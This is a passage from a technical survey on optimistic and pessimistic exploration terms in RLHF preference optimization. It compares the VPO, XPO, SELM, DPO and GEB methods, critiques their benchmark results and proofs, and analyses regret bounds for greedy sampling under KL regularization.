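On AlpacaEval, VPO leads DPO by 2.00 points after the first round but trails by 0.28 after the second and 0.04 after the third. The claim that VPO beats DPO on this benchmark is based on comparing VPO's best round, the first, with DPO's best, the third, where VPO is ahead by 0.34 points. In raw win rate, VPO leads by 2.4 points after the first round and trails after the other two. On MT-Bench, VPO leads only in the second and third rounds.

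If optimism helped by producing better data, its advantage should grow over successive rounds. SELM's advantage does grow, but VPO's disappears, even though the two methods differ mainly in which answers they make less likely. Differences of this size could also arise by chance with 805 prompts.

Any lead for VPO over DPO in this comparison could come from the value term, from how the pairs were formed, or from choosing the better of two checkpoints. Mei and colleagues formed pairs for VPO in two ways, either by ranking three answers, as SELM does, or by ranking two fresh answers from the policy. They report the better checkpoint. Taking the better of two equally good models adds 0.56 points on average if each score has an independent error of 1 point. DPO had no second attempt in their table, and none of its runs used pairs of two fresh answers.

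One row of the second-round results seems likely to contain a copying error. VPO and SELM have the same length-controlled win rate (21.84) and the same raw win rate (18.78), though their average answer lengths and MT-Bench scores differ slightly. Two separately trained models would rarely match to two decimals on both win rates.

Xie and colleagues report that XPO needed less data than versions of DPO without the bonus in a preliminary evaluation. A side-by-side comparison of VPO, XPO and SELM came only later.

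### The SFT loss in released models

In 2024, Meta used the pessimistic sign to train its widely used Llama 3 models, though it gave a different justification. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes DPO training with an added SFT loss on the preferred answers, weighted at 0.2. This is RPO's loss with the preferred answers as the baseline policy. Meta took the idea from the earlier work that added this loss to improve reasoning. Its stated reasons were practical ones, that the loss keeps the model's output in the desired format and stops the log-probability of preferred answers from falling.

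Meta's second reason concerns the same symptom that Liu and colleagues measured in their DPO runs and interpreted as overoptimization. But the symptom can occur without an overestimated reward, since DPO can widen the gap between two answers while both become less likely. An engineer can therefore have good reason to add the SFT loss without accepting the pessimistic derivation.

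## 2025 and 2026: does the value term explore, and is it needed?

The optimistic sign gave small and inconsistent gains in the 2024 experiments. Theorists have since offered two possible reasons. One is that the value term never produces optimism. The other is that a learner with a KL penalty explores well enough without it.

### The claim that the value term does nothing

Li, Oh and Li (2025) make the first argument in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. Their Lemma 3.1 states that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood alone leads to the same set of policies as fitting it with −α·J*(r) added to the loss.

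The proof starts from the optimal value, β·E[log Z(r,x)], where Z(r,x) is the average of exp(r/β) over answers from π_ref. Comparisons determine the reward only up to a shift for each prompt, so Li and colleagues replace r with the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). Z is then the sum of π over all answers, which is 1, so log Z is 0. The value term disappears, leaving the DPO loss.

The algebra is right, but the replacement changes the problem, because shifting the reward changes J* without changing the likelihood. Among all the rewards that share an optimal policy, the implicit reward is the one whose optimal value is zero, so the proof makes the value term zero by choosing that shift.

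In the three-answer example from the derivation, the three calibrated rewards fit the comparisons equally well but had optimal values of 0.76, 0.10 and 1.01, so their online losses differed. Subtracting each reward's optimal value from that reward leaves the three policies unchanged, but every J* becomes zero and all three losses become 2.25.

If the shift is left free, as in the statement of the lemma, the online objective has no minimum. If the shift may go up to some limit B, every policy can reach a value of B, so the value term again can't distinguish between policies and the lemma is true. VPO's calibration rules out such shifts by fixing the average reward under π_cal, so the lemma does not apply to VPO.

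In an appendix discussion of calibration, Li and colleagues object that the losing answers VPO uses in practice do not have an average reward of zero, as π_cal should. But Cen, Mei and colleagues impose that condition on the reward, not on π_cal, and the reward can be shifted to average zero under any fixed π_cal. A valid objection is that the losing answers change during training, while the theorem needs a fixed π_cal. In the same appendix, Li and colleagues acknowledge that SELM subtracts the reward of a reference answer, and that this leaves a log-probability term that does not vanish.

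### Other divergences

Li and colleagues extend the argument to other penalties of the form E_ref[f(u)], where u = π/π_ref and f is convex. These include the KL divergence in both directions and the Hellinger distance. After the same substitution, the value term is β·E_ref[u·f′(u) − f(u)]. For the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), this equals −β·KL(π_ref ‖ π) up to a constant. It is largest when the policy equals π_ref, so using it as an exploration bonus would reward the learner for staying at π_ref.

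They also tested this uncalibrated bonus with the Hellinger distance and the reversed KL divergence, each on two models. In three of the four cases, the win rate was 1.2 to 3.6 points lower than with the same training without a bonus.

In their most general theorem, they claim that the bonus pulls the policy to π_ref whenever u·f″(u) is monotone, and they name Pearson's χ² divergence as an example. They prove only that π_ref is a stationary point. For χ², with f(u) = (u − 1)², the bonus is β·(E_ref[u²] − 1), which is smallest at π_ref, so the bonus pushes the policy away from π_ref.

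Calibration removes the pull towards π_ref for all these penalties. Suppose the reward averages zero under π_ref. Then π_ref has a value of zero, because its average reward and its penalty are both zero. The best policy's value is at least zero, and higher unless π_ref is already the best policy. A calibrated value term is therefore smallest at π_ref, whichever divergence the penalty uses. But the term has its simple log-probability form only with the usual KL penalty.

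The paper also argues intuitively that the penalty inside J* keeps the best policy close to π_ref, so the value term mostly rewards high estimates for answers that π_ref already gives often. This is partly true. Suppose π_ref gives an answer once in a million times, β = 0.1, and all other rewards are 0. Raising this answer's estimated reward from 0 to 1 raises J* by only 0.002. But even if the answer's true reward were 1, the best policy would give it only 2 percent of the time, because always giving it would incur a KL penalty of 1.38, more than the reward. The value term gives little weight to this answer because finding it would hardly improve the objective.

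### Two meanings of optimism

To replace the old bonuses, Li and colleagues first define what a bonus should do. Write the bonus as a function L of the policy. It is optimistic if

∂/∂π_s(y|x) [ ∂L/∂π(y|x) ] < 0,

where π_s is the mixture of all the policies that have produced answers so far. The inner derivative is the push that the bonus gives to the probability of answer y. The condition requires this push to be weaker for answers that the learner has sampled more often. Since nobody can compute π_s for a language model, they use π_ref in its place.

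The value term passes this test when π_cal = π_ref, because it then equals −β·E_ref[log π] plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to π is −β·π_ref/π, and differentiating that with respect to π_ref gives −β/π, which is negative. Li and colleagues therefore list the terms that SELM, XPO and VPO use in practice as special cases of their own framework. So their criticism applies much more to how earlier papers justified the bonus than to the terms those papers used in training.

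If π_cal doesn't depend on π_ref, the inner derivative is −β·π_cal/π. This doesn't contain π_ref, so the second derivative is zero and the strict condition fails. VPO's regret theorem still covers this case.

Regret proofs use a different notion of optimism. They require the fitted reward's optimal value to be no lower than the true optimal value, apart from an allowance for sampling error. This condition concerns only the value of the best policy, so it doesn't matter how often π_ref gives any particular answer. The likelihood determines where the reward can be high, because it constrains the rewards of answers that people have compared and leaves the rest unconstrained.

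A bonus can satisfy the derivative condition and still have no effect. One of the replacements Li and colleagues propose is −E_ref[π(y|x)]. Its inner derivative is −π_ref and its second derivative is −1, so it meets the condition. But if π_ref is uniform over three answers, E_ref[π] is 1/3 for every policy, and the bonus is a constant. In the three-answer example, where nobody has tested c, it would give the learner no reason to try c. The condition treats a low probability under π_ref as a sign of uncertainty, but uncertainty in this example depends on the number of comparisons.

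Neither kind of optimism guarantees that training finds the untested answer. In the three-answer example, gradient descent moved away from c. This optimization failure is a more serious objection to the value term than Lemma 3.1 is.

### The general exploratory bonus

The replacement framework, called the general exploratory bonus (GEB), lets the reward inside the value term depend on π_ref as well, so as to cancel the pull of the penalty. The bonus becomes β·E_ref[u·f′(u) − f(u)], where u is now any function of π and π_ref that meets a derivative condition. If u depends only on π, it has to fall as π rises and stay above a small threshold. For the KL penalty, Li and colleagues test three versions:

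−E_ref[π], E_ref[1/π] and E_ref[arctanh(1 − π)].

In practice they compute each on losing answers only, so that the bonus doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones.

The third version, arctanh(1 − π), is nearly the same as the old bonus, −log π. The old bonus pushes down the log-probability of an answer with strength 1, and the third version does so with strength 1/(2 − π), which is always between 0.5 and 1. Changing the weight could remove most of that difference. The other two versions behave very differently on long texts. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a total probability of about 10^−44. The first version would push on it with that strength, and the second with strength 10^44. The training code presumably rescales these probabilities.

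None of the three has a regret bound. The theorem for GEB proves that the derivative condition holds, but the evidence that satisfying it helps is experimental.

### The comparison with VPO, XPO and SELM

Li and colleagues trained two models for three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model choosing the better answer in each pair. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's on held-out prompts, sampling 64 answers per prompt. These are the win rates, in percent, with the KL penalty:

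| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| GEB, −π | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71 | 74.98 |

The older bonuses show no consistent benefit. Each beats DPO on one model and loses to it on the other, with gaps of at most 1.5 points. XPO and SELM both add an average of log π to the DPO loss, yet XPO is 2.2 points ahead of SELM on Mistral and 1.8 points behind it on Llama.

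Li and colleagues repeated the DPO and GEB runs five times. The standard deviation between runs was about 1 point, so two runs of the same method would typically differ by more than 1 point. Over five runs, the GEB versions led DPO by 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and by 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama. Across both models and three penalties, 13 of the 18 comparisons with DPO had a p-value below 0.05. This is reasonable evidence that GEB improves on DPO in this set-up.

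These results are not evidence that GEB improves on the other bonuses. The best GEB version leads the best older method by 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.8 on Llama, and nobody repeated the runs for VPO, XPO or SELM. On Mistral, the arctanh version and XPO have the same win rate. Li and colleagues also ran the older methods themselves while proposing a replacement for them, and for the main results they used the best of several bonus weights between 1 and 10^−8. If five equally good settings each have a random error of 1 point, the best will look 1.2 points better than it is, on average. DPO has no such weight to choose. The paper mentions no second reward model for the test, so the same model probably picked the preferred responses in training and scored the results.

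On AlpacaEval 2.0, two of the three GEB versions of the Llama model beat DPO, scoring 28.27 and 26.10 percent against 25.72, and the third scored 24.90. All three beat DPO on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Li and colleagues did not run VPO, XPO or SELM on either benchmark.

They also looked for exploration directly. In the last round, models trained with GEB gave more answers that have low probability under π_ref, but the variety of the wording barely changed. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2 percent for DPO and between 84.2 and 84.5 percent for GEB.

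The clearest gains came from a test built to require exploration. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems, removed those that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. With 16 attempts per problem, the GEB models solved 64.6 to 65.8 percent of OlympiadBench, compared with 57.8 percent for DPO, and 28.2 to 29.5 percent of AIME 2025, compared with 23.2 percent. In a simulated 1,000-arm bandit where the starting policy rarely chose the best arm, all three GEB versions found that arm, while DPO settled on a worse one.

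These results support adding some bonus when good answers are rare under π_ref, the setting in which Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO can fail. Both tests compared GEB only with DPO, so they can't show whether the older value term would have done as well.

### Learning without any optimism

The second challenge is that the learner may not need the value term, even if the term is optimistic. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* analyses a method that resembles XPO without its bonus. In each round, the learner draws one answer from its current policy and one from π_ref, fits the reward by plain maximum likelihood, and switches to the best policy for that reward. The method is "greedy" because it uses the fitted reward without adjusting it. Its regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds T, whereas the bounds for VPO and XPO grow like √T. Over a million rounds,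 √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14.

Two consequences of the KL penalty make this possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any candidate reward satisfies

e^(−1/β) ≤ π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β).

A KL-regularized learner can never stop giving an answer that π_ref gives, unlike the two-armed learner in the section on adaptive control, which could abandon the better arm forever.

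The other consequence, which also explains the faster offline rates, is that the loss in value grows only with the square of the reward error:

J*(r*) − J(r*,π_r) ≤ (1/β)·E_π′[(r − r*)²],

where π′ is the best policy for some reward between r and r*.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* combines the two in a short argument, here for a learner that sees scores directly. Any two candidate policies differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β) in how often they give an answer. The data from earlier rounds therefore cover π′ too, at the cost of that factor. After t rounds, the mean squared error of the fitted reward on earlier answers is of order log(mT/δ)/t, where m is the number of candidate rewards, so under π′ it is at most e^(2/β) times as large. Adding up 1/t over all rounds gives log T, and the regret is at most a constant times

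(1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T·log(mT/δ).

The paper extends this to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The 2025 proof instead counts how often a new answer can still be informative, which adds a dimension d to the bound. The exponential factor is e^(1/β) in the theorem but (4/β)·e^(2/β + 1) in the proof. The proof's factor is about 80 for β = 1 and about 53 billion for β = 0.1. Regret cannot exceed 2 per round with these rewards, so at β = 0.1 the bound gives no information for the first 26 billion rounds, even with d and the logarithms set to 1.

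Both papers also cover general preferences, where A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A. No reward can describe such preferences, so the value term has no direct counterpart there. Covering them makes the constant larger, and in the 2025 proof it grows like e^(9/β).

### What optimism still buys

The factor e^(2/β) arises because the learner rarely samples an answer whose reward it underestimates, so its own data contain little evidence of the error. Suppose a learner sees scores directly, π_ref gives answers A and B equally often, β = 0.1, and the learner knows that A's reward is 0.5. If B's true reward is 1 and the estimate is 0, the policy gives B only 0.7 percent of the time and loses 0.49 in value, but the mean squared error on its own answers is 0.007. If B's true reward is 0 and the estimate is 1, the loss is again 0.49, but the policy gives B 99.3 percent of the time and the mean squared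 error is 0.99, about 150 times as large.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) turns this into a general lemma. If the estimate is at least as high as the true reward for every answer, the loss in value is at most 1/β times the mean squared error under the learner's own policy. This holds because replacing the true reward with the estimate moves probability towards the answers with the largest errors. The proof no longer has to pass from one policy to another, so the factor e^(2/β) disappears from the bound. The bound still depends on the dimension d, which counts how many times the learner can be surprised.

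*When Greedy Sampling Explores* describes the resulting trade-off. Greedy learning has the better bound when the KL penalty is strong, and explicit upper bounds on the reward have the better one as the penalty weakens. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the comparison is between e^(2/β) and d:

| β | Most that a policy can multiply an answer's probability | d above which the greedy bound is smaller |
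|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 485 million |

The lemma doesn't apply to VPO or XPO as it stands, because it requires an estimate that is too high for every answer, whereas the value term only keeps the value of the best policy from being too low.

XPO's lower bound is consistent with the greedy method's upper bound, which grows logarithmically in T but can have a very large constant. The greedy method, like online DPO, starts at π_ref, so in the two-answer problem of Xie and colleagues it can also stay at least 1/8 below the best value for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01, this means a regret of about 17,000 with constant probability, while the greedy upper bound is around 10^90.

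The 2025 paper leaves open whether the exponential factor is a weakness of the proof or of greedy learning itself. The lower bound also partly answers this question by showing that some exponential growth in 1/β is unavoidable without optimism. The exponent lies between 1/(8β) and 2/β, which is still a very wide range.

Optimism avoids the delay in that problem because there are only two candidate policies, and trying the second quickly reveals which is better. If the policy class has no such structure, XPO's bound can also become exponential in 1/β through its coverability term. So optimism provably helps when good answers are rare under π_ref but a few trials can rule out most of the alternatives.

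The greedy guarantee is probably uninformative for language models. If training makes each token of a 100-token answer 23 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes about a billion times more likely. With rewards between 0 and 1, that requires 1/β to be at least 20.7, which makes the factor (1/β)·e^(2/β) at least about 2 × 10^19.

The simulations in the 2025 paper use six answers, rewards linear in a small set of features, and β = 1, with further greedy runs at β = 1/2 and 1/3. At β = 1, the greedy learner's regret grew at nearly the same rate as that of optimistic learners and ended slightly higher. Cen and colleagues also used β = 1 in the 10-answer bandit where VPO had a small advantage. Both experiments are therefore far from the small values of β where the theory predicts a large difference.

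### Greedy learning from a fixed dataset

The 2025 paper makes the same case against pessimism. With a fixed dataset and the Bradley–Terry model, the greedy policy comes within ε of the best regularized value after

(6/β)·e^(2/β + 1)·C_D·log(m/δ)/ε

comparisons, where C_D is the largest ratio between how often π_ref would produce a pair of answers and how often that pair occurs in the data. The paper describes this as coverage of a single policy. But that policy is π_ref, and every candidate policy stays within a factor e^(1/β) of π_ref, so data that cover π_ref cover all of them.

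If the comparisons come from π_ref, C_D is about 1 and the greedy policy needs no pessimism when β is large. With β = 1, a million candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, about 200,000 comparisons are enough for ε = 0.01. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that number to about 10^14.

Pessimism still has an advantage when the data leave out answers that π_ref can give. In the three-answer example, nobody compared c with anything, so C_D is infinite and the greedy guarantee is vacuous. The guarantee for regularized preference optimization still holds for a policy that chooses only between a and b, as long as the baseline also leaves out c.
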